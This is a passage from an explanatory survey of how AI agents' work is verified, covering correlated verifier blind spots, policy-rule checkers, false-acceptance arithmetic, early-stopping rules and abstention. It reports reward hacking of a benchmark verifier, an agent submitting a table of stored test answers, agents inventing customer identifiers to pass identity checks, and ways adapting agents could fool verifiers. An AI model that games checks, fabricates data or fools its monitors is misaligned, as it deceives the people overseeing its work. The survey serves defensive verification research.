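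More checks by the same model may not help with such errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong output its own probability α of passing a check, so that it passes k checks with probability αᵏ. The overall false acceptance rate is the average of αᵏ over the generator's wrong outputs. In a hypothetical example, a tenth of the wrong outputs always pass (α = 1) and each of the others passes a check 10% of the time (α = 0.1). A single check accepts 19% of wrong outputs. Five independent checks that each accepted 19% would together accept only about 0.02%, but here five checks still accept 10%, because no number of checks catches the outputs that always pass.

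A verifier's average false acceptance rate depends on which errors the generator makes. Developers therefore have to measure it on that generator's own errors, since the verifier may be much better at catching other mistakes.

There is some direct evidence of shared blind spots. Zhang and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) as finding that a model's errors correlate with those of a judge from the same family. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers about medical images without knowing which model had written each one. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

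A verifier from another model family may help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Their errors may still be correlated. If overlap means the number of items both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, two independent judges that each err on 20% of items would overlap by about 11%.

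Combining judges also combines their faults. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in the coding tasks as requirements, so requiring every judge to approve would reject any work that GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected. Some errors are also hard for any judge to catch. Judges tend to miss more of a stronger generator's errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which tested 15 verifiers on the work of 15 generators, suggests this is because stronger generators made fewer obvious slips, such as self-contradictions, so their wrong solutions were more coherent.

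Running the work can expose an error that every model shares. The Django patch will crash on the year 476 even if the verifier misreads `format` just as the agent did. A shared blind spot can still hide the error if it keeps the verifier from trying an early year, much as the consensus challenger checked the wrong step. In two experiments, the skills that VeriHarness learned from its failures included a warning that recomputing a value and getting the same result as the other attempts doesn't confirm that it is right.

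### Rules that run while the model reasons

Agent-as-a-Verifier is slow partly because it has to devise new checks for each claim. *Interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research, prepares most of its checks before the agent starts by having a language model turn each rule in a written policy into code. For example, a store's policy might require refunds to go to the original payment method. Before a refund goes through, the code compares its destination with the original payment method. If they differ, the code blocks the refund and sends the agent the reason.

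Checking free-form reasoning takes an extra step, because the code needs specific facts, such as the next move in a maze. At regular intervals, Interwhen starts a second copy of the model from the point the original has reached and asks it to extract those facts while the original continues. If a check fails, Interwhen discards what the original has written since that point and has it continue with the feedback. Actions that change something have to wait for their checks. After five unsuccessful corrections, Interwhen returns no solution. In *Introducing Interwhen*, Lara and Sharma present this strictness as deliberate.

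Checking early can improve the final answer. With the same checks and up to four attempts, Interwhen solved 97.9% of mazes, compared with 88.8% when it checked only finished answers.

These are the results for Qwen3-30B on customer-service tasks for a phone company, from τ²-bench.

| Checks | Success rate | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
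| Plus rules learned from earlier runs | 71.1% | 97% |
| Plus a check for missing steps | 87.7% | 97% |

Total token use hardly changed, probably because early feedback kept the model from pursuing bad ideas. Most checks run in parallel with the reasoning, so a run that breaks no rules should take little extra time.

Most of the gain came from rules that weren't in the policy. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. The researchers found such differences by reading earlier runs. A company with only a written policy should therefore expect a result closer to 42% than to 88%, at least until it studies its own agent's failures. Stronger models may also benefit less. On travel-booking tasks, the full set of checks raised GPT-5.4's score only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

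Interwhen can also write its checks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and prove that each one matches a formal version of its rule. A person still has to confirm that the formal version matches the written policy, and a proof doesn't make a vague rule precise. On a safety benchmark, one rule was that agents should not use tools before they had the necessary information. The cautious checks built from such rules sometimes blocked legitimate work.

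Bhat and colleagues analyze false alarms with a simple model in which a run switches between following the policy and violating it. At each step, a compliant run starts violating the policy with probability δ, and a violating run returns to compliance with probability γ. In the long run, a run is compliant γ/(γ + δ) of the time, which is 50% if both probabilities are 5%.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a verifier catches 80% of violations and its feedback fixes 70% of those. The probability of recovery becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 57%, and long-run compliance rises to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.05), or 92%. If the verifier also raises a false alarm on 20% of compliant steps, and 30% of those alarms lead the model into a violation, the probability of going wrong rises from 5% to 10% and compliance falls to 85%. This calculation assumes that a run can recover from a violation, which isn't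 true once a refund has gone to the wrong person, so actions like that have to wait for a check.

### No training against an attacker

Agent-as-a-Verifier and VeriHarness are adversarial in that they try to refute the agent's work. But unlike some critics, they were not trained against an agent that was trying to deceive them, and none of the results above is an attack success rate. The same is true of LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores runs, and Interwhen, which enforces rules.

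Mistakes that verifiers make with honest agents suggest where an attacker might succeed. Agent-as-a-Verifier accepted a faulty database recovery because it relied on data that the agent had changed, and a dishonest agent could change such data on purpose. Its roles were also less separate in the experiments than in the design. A sandbox restricted the programs that the verifier ran, but only written instructions limited which tools each role could use. Interwhen can read an agent's tool calls directly, but when it checks reasoning, it relies on the model's own account of what the model is doing.

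Developers could harden these systems with attacks like those Zeng and colleagues used on graders, but slow verdicts would make this time-consuming. Their attack loop allows up to 45 attacks per task. If Agent-as-a-Verifier took 20 minutes to judge each one, judging all 45 would take 15 hours.

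## From error rates to a decision to accept, stop or abstain

Before acting on a verifier's verdicts, a developer needs to know how often they are wrong. Measuring this requires a set of runs with trusted labels, and the measured error rates depend on which runs are in that set.

### Testing a verifier on labeled runs

Gaia2 is a benchmark of 1,120 everyday tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as moving an appointment after a friend suggests another time. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes its verifier. For each task, people write a reference run, the shortest sequence of actions that makes the necessary changes. The verifier checks whether each reference action matches one of the agent's, ignoring actions that only read data. Details such as which email the agent answers must match exactly, while a language model judges whether two messages mean the same thing.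 The agent must also keep the reference order where one action depends on another. On timed tasks, it can act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

A verifier like this fails any agent that reaches the goal in a different way, for example by sending a message through another app. The task writers try to avoid this by writing each task so that only one set of changes is correct.

Meta's researchers first tested the verifier on altered copies of the reference runs. Some alterations keep a run correct, as rewording an email might, and others make it wrong, such as replying to the wrong email. The verifier's verdict should change only when the alteration makes the run wrong. Like the unit tests programmers write for small pieces of code, these tests are quick to repeat after every change to the verifier. But the researchers acknowledge that the tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and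 may not resemble what real agents do.

The researchers therefore also labeled 450 real runs by hand. They compared their verifier with a plain judge, which used the same language model but received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
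| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | about 0.5% |
| Plain judge | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 | about 33% |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that are good, and recall is the share of good runs that the verifier accepts. Together with the rate of agreement with the labels, they imply that about a third of the 450 runs were good. A judge that rejected every run would therefore have agreed with the labels about two thirds of the time, nearly as often as the plain judge did.

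A rate of 0.5% means only one or two wrong acceptances among roughly 300 bad runs, so the true rate could plausibly be 2%. The figures also depend on the language model inside the verifier. The researchers had tuned the prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, and recall fell to 0.89 when they switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7. A developer who changes the model should repeat the test.

### Separate error rates for ordinary work and attacks

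An agent in training still learned to get past the first version of this verifier. In early reinforcement learning experiments, the agent worked on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. It learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code that contained no useful information, and the language model comparing the message with the reference answer wrongly accepted it. The researchers stopped this exploit by adding a general check on the style of the agent's messages, and they report no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lists checks against hacking as a standard part of the verifier.

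The 450 labeled runs couldn't have predicted this, because they came from agents attempting the tasks in the ordinary way.

A single false acceptance rate for ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks hides the difference between them. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of ordinary bad work and 60% of deliberate attacks (invented figures). If 5% of the bad runs in a test set are attacks, its overall false acceptance rate is 4.9%. If half the bad runs are attacks, the rate is 31%. The verifier is the same in both cases, and neither rate describes how often it will accept bad work from an honest agent or a dishonest one. VerifierBench avoids this problem by separating ordinary mistakes from attacks.

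The two rates also need different statistics. If a random sample of ordinary bad work contains 300 runs and the verifier rejects all of them, its false acceptance rate on similar work is probably below 1%. Three hundred failed attacks don't justify the same conclusion, because attacks aren't a random sample. The next attacker may try something different, and once an attack works, the attacker can repeat it.

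### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

With only "good" or "bad" labels, we can't tell whether a verifier found the actual mistake. A verifier may reject bad work because of its style, as some verifiers in the prover-verifier games probably did. An agent could then learn to change the style without fixing the mistake.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets in which experts have marked or described the errors in long solutions, on subjects including medicine, science, law, Python programming and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers tested whether models could tell correct solutions from flawed ones, and whether they could name the same error as the expert. They scored the first task with F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a perfect verifier scores 1. These are the best results among models from 2024 and 2025.

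| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the error | Human experts naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with a right conclusion but faulty reasoning | – | 40% | 26% |

A model can be good at recognizing flawed solutions and still have trouble saying what is wrong with them. On the science solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at the first task but worse at the second. The hardest arguments were those that correctly judged a program but gave bad reasons. A critic that makes such arguments would look accurate if only its verdicts were tested.

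The scores for naming errors are less certain than those for verdicts, because a language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and even experts often disagreed about what was wrong with the Python arguments. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the errors in the datasets may differ from those of deceptive models. Some were genuine mistakes by models, and others came from experts or from models that the researchers had told to introduce a flaw. The datasets are therefore a good test of whether a critic finds real errors, but they can't replace a test with an agent that adapts to the critic.

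### How much accepted work is good

Once a developer has both error rates, the next thing to work out is how far to trust an accepted piece of work. This also depends on how much of the submitted work is good. Let p be the share of submitted work that is good, t the share of good work that the verifier accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. The accepted work consists of good work, pt, and bad work, (1 − p)f, so the share of accepted work that is good is

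pt/(pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 patches and 100 of them are good. A verifier that accepts 95% of good patches (t = 95%) and 5% of bad ones (f = 5%) accepts 95 of the good patches and 45 of the 900 bad ones. Only 95 of the 140 accepted patches, or 68%, are good, even though the verifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of patch.

| Good work submitted (p) | False acceptance rate (f) | Accepted work that is good |
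|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 99% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% |

In the last row, an adapting agent has raised the false acceptance rate from 5% to 50% while still doing good work half the time. If the share of good work also dropped to 10%, only 17% of the accepted work would be good.

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that accepted work is good are the odds before the check multiplied by t/f, which is 19 for this verifier. At p = 10%, the odds before the check are 1 to 9, so an acceptance raises them to 19 to 9, or a probability of 68%. To reach 95%, the verifier would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.6%.

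The ARE verifier's precision of 0.99 therefore applies only when about a third of the runs are good. With an agent that succeeds in 5% of its runs, a false acceptance rate of 0.5% would give a precision of about 91%. If the actual false acceptance rate is 2%, the precision would be about 71%. The plain judge's precision would be about 12% for the same agent.

How high the share needs to be depends on the consequences. If the harm from accepting a bad patch is 19 times the benefit from accepting a good one, accepting is worthwhile only when the patch has more than a 95% chance of being good. A developer might accept a much lower probability for a draft that someone will read anyway.

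### False alarms over many steps

Stopping a bad run early saves time and can prevent damage, but checking every step creates many chances to stop a good run by mistake. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and errors are independent, the verifier will stop about 39% of good 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The same calculation gives the probability that a bad attempt passes at least once when it has many chances.

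Keeping false alarms to 5% of runs over 50 independent checks would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per check. A verifier that strict will probably miss more of the runs that are going wrong. In practice, as with repeated attempts, the verifier's errors aren't independent. False alarms tend to fall on the same few runs, so the share of runs affected will probably be lower than 39%. Developers can't work out that share from the error rate for a single step, so they have to measure false alarms over entire runs.

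Even when a verifier's scores are accurate probabilities, stopping runs with low scores can stop too many good ones. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, shown here with 100,000 runs. A verifier gives 99,000 of them a 0.5% chance of success, and 495 succeed. It gives the other 1,000 a 50% chance, and 500 succeed. Both scores match the actual success rates, but a rule that stops every run with a score of 1% or less would stop 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

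### Adding up the evidence

E-valuator is a method that turns the scores from any verifier into a rule for stopping a run. It looks at the whole sequence of scores so far, instead of reacting to each one separately, and calculates the ratio

M = (probability of these scores in a failing run)/(probability of these scores in a successful run)

M starts at 1 and rises when the scores look more like those of a failing run. The developer sets α, the largest share of successful runs that the method may stop, and the method stops a run when M reaches 1/α.

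In this invented example, the verifier rates each step as good or doubtful. It rates 40% of the steps in failing runs as doubtful, compared with 10% in successful runs, and the steps are independent. Each doubtful rating then multiplies M by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each good rating multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. With α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

| Step | Rating | M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubtful | 4 |
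| 2 | Good | 2.7 |
| 3 | Doubtful | 10.7 |
| 4 | Doubtful | 42.7, so the run stops |

One doubtful step isn't enough to stop the run, and good steps cancel some of the earlier suspicion.

The threshold works because, in a successful run, M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. On average, the next rating multiplies M by 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Likewise, M has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 in a successful run, no matter how many steps the run takes. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it holds even if the steps aren't independent, as long as the ratio is exact.

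### Setting the threshold in practice

Nobody knows the exact ratio for a real agent, so E-valuator estimates it from past runs with known results, called calibration runs. A simple statistical model uses the scores so far to predict the probability g that the run will succeed. If a share π of the calibration runs succeeded, the estimated ratio is

M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

For example, if 60% of the calibration runs succeeded and the model gives the current run a 10% chance, M is 9 × 1.5, or 13.5.

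Because M is now an estimate, the threshold 1/α no longer guarantees anything. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from a separate group of calibration runs. They record the highest value that M reached in each successful run, then choose a threshold high enough that, with confidence 1 − δ, it would stop at most a share α of successful runs. With α and δ both at 5%, this takes at least 59 successful runs, and with exactly 59 the threshold is the highest value that any of them reached. With both at 1%, it takes at least 459, which may be more than an agent that rarely succeeds can provide.

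This guarantee limits how often the method stops good runs (false rejections). It doesn't limit how many bad runs finish, so a method that never stopped anything would satisfy it. Developers who worry more about bad runs can swap the roles of good and bad runs to limit missed failures instead, but they then have no guarantee about false rejections.

### What E-valuator achieved

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of math problems and questions, with three agents. False alarms stayed within the chosen limit in all of them. The table shows the results with a 40% limit for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

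| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score with no adjustment | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a threshold from calibration runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stopped more than twice as many failing runs as the other method that stayed within the limit on false alarms. It did so partly by raising more false alarms, so comparing the two at equal false alarm rates would be fairer. The 40% limit is also very lenient. If half the runs were good, 76% of those that E-valuator let finish would be good, which may be acceptable for trivia questions but not for refunds.

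The token savings were modest too. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The number of tokens per correct answer therefore hardly changed. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy. Early stopping would be more useful if a failing run could do damage, but these experiments didn't include such tasks.

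### When the agent changes

E-valuator's guarantee assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A new model, a new harness or harder tasks can break this assumption even without any attempt at deception.

Suppose an agent adapts to the verifier and learns to make failing runs that get the same scores as successful ones. The successful runs haven't changed, so the method still stops few of them and the guarantee on false alarms still holds. But M no longer rises in failing runs, so the method stops almost none of those either, and a developer who watched only the false alarm rate wouldn't notice. If the developer had chosen to limit missed failures instead, the guarantee would fail.

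Recalibrating on recent runs can help, provided the new labels come from a source the agent hasn't learned to fool. The developer also has to let some suspicious runs finish, because there is no way to observe whether a stopped run would have succeeded. If the agent keeps training, each calibration is based on an earlier version of it. Once successful and failed runs get similar scores, changing the threshold can't separate them, and the verifier needs new evidence or new training.

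### Abstaining and asking a person

A system that can't tell whether an answer is right can abstain, which means withholding the answer or passing it to someone else. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses a conversation between two models to decide which answers to report. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge its weakest claim. If the verifier challenges a claim, the prover has to defend it and may change its answer. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Neither model receives special training.

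The tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark of expert knowledge.

| Prover and verifier | Benchmark | Answers reported | Reported answers correct | Withheld answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Same, with at least one challenge | GPQA Diamond | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
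| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On GPQA Diamond, the conversation method clearly separated better answers from worse ones, but a simpler method did at least as well. The simpler method had Sonnet answer each question eight times and reported an answer only when all eight agreed. It reported answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. The conversation method used fewer model calls, three to six per question instead of eight. The two methods also made different mistakes. Both were confident on 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were correct.

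On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted were correct less often than those it didn't accept. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. They suggest that such a reversal warns users, even without ground truth, that the verifier can't judge the questions reliably. This seems wrong, because nobody can see the reversal without knowing which answers are correct. A developer would need a labeled sample of questions from a new subject before relying on the verifier there.

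Sedoc and colleagues propose sending the withheld answers to a stronger model or a person, but didn't test this. In their results, the system with Sonnet and Haiku reported 152 of the 198 answers, 24 of them wrong, and withheld 46. A person who answered all 46 correctly would raise accuracy from 77% to 88%. The 24 wrong answers would remain because that person would never see them. The GPT-5.4 pair reported only two wrong answers, so a perfect reviewer could raise its accuracy to 99%, but would have to answer 113 questions.

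Human reviewers make mistakes, and the cases they receive are likely to be the hardest ones. In the medical data from *FindTheFlaws*, a single clinician named the expert-confirmed error less than half as often as the best model did. Sending such a case to one clinician could replace a good verdict with a worse one. A developer should therefore measure reviewers' error rates on the cases they will actually receive, as for any other verifier.

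Abstaining can also do more harm for an agent than for a system that answers questions, because an agent that stops after changing half the entries in a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had never started. Asking for approval before the first change avoids this, but adds to the delay that live checking already causes.

The method also assumes that the prover argues for the answer it actually rates best. Sedoc and colleagues warn that a prover which argues strategically could defeat the method. The system would then report wrong answers with high confidence, and a person who reviewed only the withheld answers would never see them.

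## Why long, open-ended tasks are hard to verify

Error rates and thresholds depend on labels that separate good runs from bad ones, and long, open-ended tasks rarely have them. Suppose a health charity asks an agent to investigate whether vitamin D is linked to depression and write a report with a recommendation. The agent searches the literature, analyzes data from a public health survey and delivers 20 pages a few hours later. The charity has no test suite for this report and would have trouble writing one.

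### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The request leaves out much of what the charity wants, such as whether the report should cover children and how much evidence would justify recommending supplements. A verifier has to guess these details, and a wrong guess can lead it to reject a useful report or accept a useless one.

Coding tasks give the clearest measurements of what happens when checks cover only part of what a user wants. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task came with a full specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined these features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The specification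 required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. The difference between the two pass rates was at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and reached 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. Program size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in this difference. These are two of the worst cases, with an earlier version of one for comparison.

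| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler, final version | 97% | 0% |
| C compiler, earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% |

The final "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The agent had already written a real compiler, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on those tests. The database failed because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns that came from a join, even though each feature worked alone.

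Zhao and colleagues call the difference in pass rates the "reward hacking gap", although they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A program can have this gap without any cheating, because a combined test fails if any one of its features fails. If each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a test of five features passes 77% of the time, which is 18 percentage points less often than a test of one feature.

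Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and several others barely changed. The charity's problem is also harder. In SpecBench, the specification was complete and only the visible tests were inadequate. If the charity's request leaves something out, a hidden test based on that request will leave it out too.

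The verifier could ask the charity what it meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a system called NL2Spec that turns written requirements into logical formulas and asks the user about ambiguous parts. Between 44% and 86% of its formulas had the right meaning, depending on how it resolved the ambiguities. Valid formulas can easily have the wrong meaning. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of its translations were valid but only 24.8% were correct. A verifier can still approve bad work if it checks that work perfectly against a wrong formula.

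Asking questions also helps only with ambiguities that somebody notices. The charity may not realize it cares about children until it reads a draft that leaves them out.

### When the experts are wrong

Even when the request is clear, the verifier has to determine which of the report's claims are true. Checking each claim against its cited source isn't enough, because the source may be outdated or disputed, and some claims combine several papers without citing any. The usual alternative is to ask experts.

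*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably experts can check AI-written reports. PhD-level specialists proposed questions in fields where they had published, AI systems wrote reports on those questions, and the specialists judged sentences from the reports. The researchers had hidden 143 sentences with known answers among them. They had planted an error in 120 of these, such as swapping cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly.

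The result mainly shows that experts often overlook a planted error, even in their own field. It doesn't show that they are wrong about 40% of ordinary claims, because someone who rejected all 143 sentences without reading them would have scored 84%.

Huang and colleagues therefore treat the labels as provisional. Their protocol, called *audit-then-score*, has four steps:

1. A model, the challenger, judges every claim in the benchmark.
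2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, compares this with the recorded reasons for the current label and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The benchmark scores the challenger against the updated labels.

With the experts as auditors and a stronger challenger in each round, accuracy on the hidden sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to 85.3% and 90.9%. The three audits took about half as much expert time as the original labeling. The next table shows the experts' verdicts before and after an audit, as shares of the hidden sentences. Its totals match the first round's accuracy figures.

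| Expert at first | Challenger | Expert right after audit | Expert wrong after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | 0% |
| Right | Wrong | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 22.4% | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0% | 11.2% |

When only one of them was right, the expert's final verdict was right about four times out of five. When both were wrong, the audit corrected nothing, since the protocol reviews only disagreements. A later challenger can still find such an error only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

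The experiment is good evidence that auditing catches errors experts overlook, although some of the improvement may come simply from taking a second look. It provides much less evidence about real scientific disputes, because the researchers could only score hidden sentences that had undisputed answers. If studies of vitamin D disagree, a better argument about the existing papers may not settle the question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers can only review published literature, not run new experiments.

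They also warn that repeated updates could fit the labels to the challengers' style of reasoning. They plan to have experts review the benchmark again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

Checking every claim is also expensive. The team's own verifier, running on GPT-4.1, judged 83.4% of the test claims correctly at a cost of $1.16 per claim. At those rates, checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $230 and produce about 33 wrong verdicts. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

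### Analyses left out of the report

A report can mislead even if every claim in it is true. An agent might analyze survey data in a dozen ways and report only the one that showed a link.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) tried something similar with vitamin D and depression. They gave two agents the same data from a US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both agents had to use methods an epidemiologist could defend, but could choose which people to include and which other factors to adjust for. The outcome was a score from 0 to 27 on a depression questionnaire. The table converts both results to the same unit for comparison.

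| Agent's goal | Change in score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The numbers are compatible, although Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions. The second analysis couldn't rule out the link seen in the first, because its interval includes −0.045. The link is also tiny, since a large difference of 50 nmol/L would go with a difference of about 0.2 points on the questionnaire.

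But the charity would probably draw opposite conclusions from the two reports, and a verifier that reran the code would confirm the numbers in both. Rerunning an analysis can't reveal how many others the agent tried. Even if there were no link, an agent that tried enough analyses would probably get a result that looked significant, just as it can get bad work past a verifier if it makes enough attempts.

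Fa and Culjak argue that data analysis differs from programming, where running another test can rule out some faulty programs. Trying another method on the same data mostly gives an analyst another result to choose from, and only new measurements can rule out the competing explanations.

Fa and Culjak propose requiring the agent's best attempts to refute a claim along with the claim itself. For example, depressed people may have less vitamin D because they spend less time outdoors in sunlight. An agent could test whether the link between vitamin D and depression disappears among people who spend the same amount of time outside. Researchers used to skip many such tests because they took too long, but agents make them faster to run. Fa and Culjak also want journals to require code that reviewers can run, and to encourage reviewers to use agents to try to refute the main claim.

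One system, POPPER, designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and combines the results while limiting false positives. In a comparison, it performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians and took much less time. But POPPER uses only existing data, so it couldn't show, for example, whether giving people vitamin D would make them less depressed.

An agent can also report only the tests that its claim survived, for example by running 30 and reporting the ten it passed. To detect this, a verifier needs a record of everything the agent ran, which most research systems don't make public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in machine learning. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released execution traces or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices)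 needed to reproduce a run.

Even a complete trace of the reported run doesn't show how many runs came before it. A log of every run in the project, which the agent can't edit, would be better evidence. Ding and colleagues describe an early precedent in the "Robot Scientist" program for yeast genetics, which recorded its hypotheses and the origin of its results in machine-readable form. But such a log covers only the systems connected to it, so somebody could run the same agent ten times elsewhere and submit the most impressive report.

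### Harm that doesn't appear in the report

An agent can produce an excellent report and still do damage along the way. It might upload confidential patient records to an outside service to analyze them. A verifier that reads only the report would miss this.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents complete a task while breaking the rules. It used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent can pass even if it changes a booking without checking the customer's identity. The study counted a run as a *safe success* only if it reached the correct database and the agent verified identities, obtained consent for irreversible changes and invented no data. In most of the setups tested, fewer than 5% of runs were safe successes.

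The obvious remedy is to check the trajectory as well as the outcome, but this requires a rule for every kind of harm and a trajectory that contains the evidence. For example, a rule against uploading patient records won't catch an agent that runs a program that sends them if the log shows only the program's name.

Sometimes the harm comes only from combining several runs. Suppose one agent asks a clinic's database for the average depression score of ten patients, and another asks for the average of nine of them. Each request may be allowed, but anyone with both answers can calculate the tenth patient's score. A verifier that checked each run separately could correctly approve both and still miss the leak.

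Comparing every run with every other quickly becomes impractical, because a thousand runs contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A verifier can instead compare only runs that have something in common, such as requests about the same patients. That would catch the two averages, but the developer has to guess in advance what connects the runs.

Formal methods don't yet solve this problem. Dantas and colleagues point out that checking agents separately can't detect collusion or failures that spread from one agent to another. Checking them together is much harder, because ten agents that can each be in ten states have ten billion combined states. Their review found only two studies that tried to verify systems of several agents, and both simplified the task by modeling the whole system as a single process. Even the verified single-agent systems handled plans of only 5 to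 30 actions, far fewer than an agent takes in several hours of research.

### What an agent's reasoning can show

Some questions about a run seem to require knowing why the agent did something. Suppose the agent drops an analysis that found no link between vitamin D and depression. It may have found a fault in the data, or it may have been keeping only results that supported a link. The tool calls and the final report could be identical in both cases.

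The agent's written reasoning may reveal which it was. In the Terminal-Bench attacks, a judge detected exploits more accurately when it had the agent's reasoning. But the same model writes that reasoning, which may not match what led to the action. Dantas and colleagues note that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify the plan when asked to review it.

In the customer-service experiments, some agents produced misleading text by inventing customer identifiers to get past the identity check. This accounted for most violations among the agents that completed the most tasks. A verifier that believed such an agent would conclude that the customer had supplied the identifier.

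Comparing each identifier with the conversation and the database would catch this. Sah and colleagues propose such a check, and Dantas and colleagues found none in the systems they reviewed. The check works because there is an independent record of what the customer said, but there is no such record of why an agent dropped an analysis.

A developer could test the agent's explanation by changing the data. If the agent says it dropped the analysis because of a fault in the data, the developer could keep the fault but alter the numbers so that the analysis supports a link. If the agent now keeps the analysis, the stated reason was probably not the real one. The developer would have to repeat the test several times, because agents can behave differently each time, and would need a separate test for each explanation.

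Training can also make a model's reasoning less useful. If developers penalize reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning it less. Both changes look the same to a verifier that relies on the reasoning.

### Agents that work around a block

A verifier can block a forbidden action that it recognizes, but the agent still has to finish its task. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, a verifier reviewed each action before it took effect. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent received an explanation and could try again, up to three times per turn.

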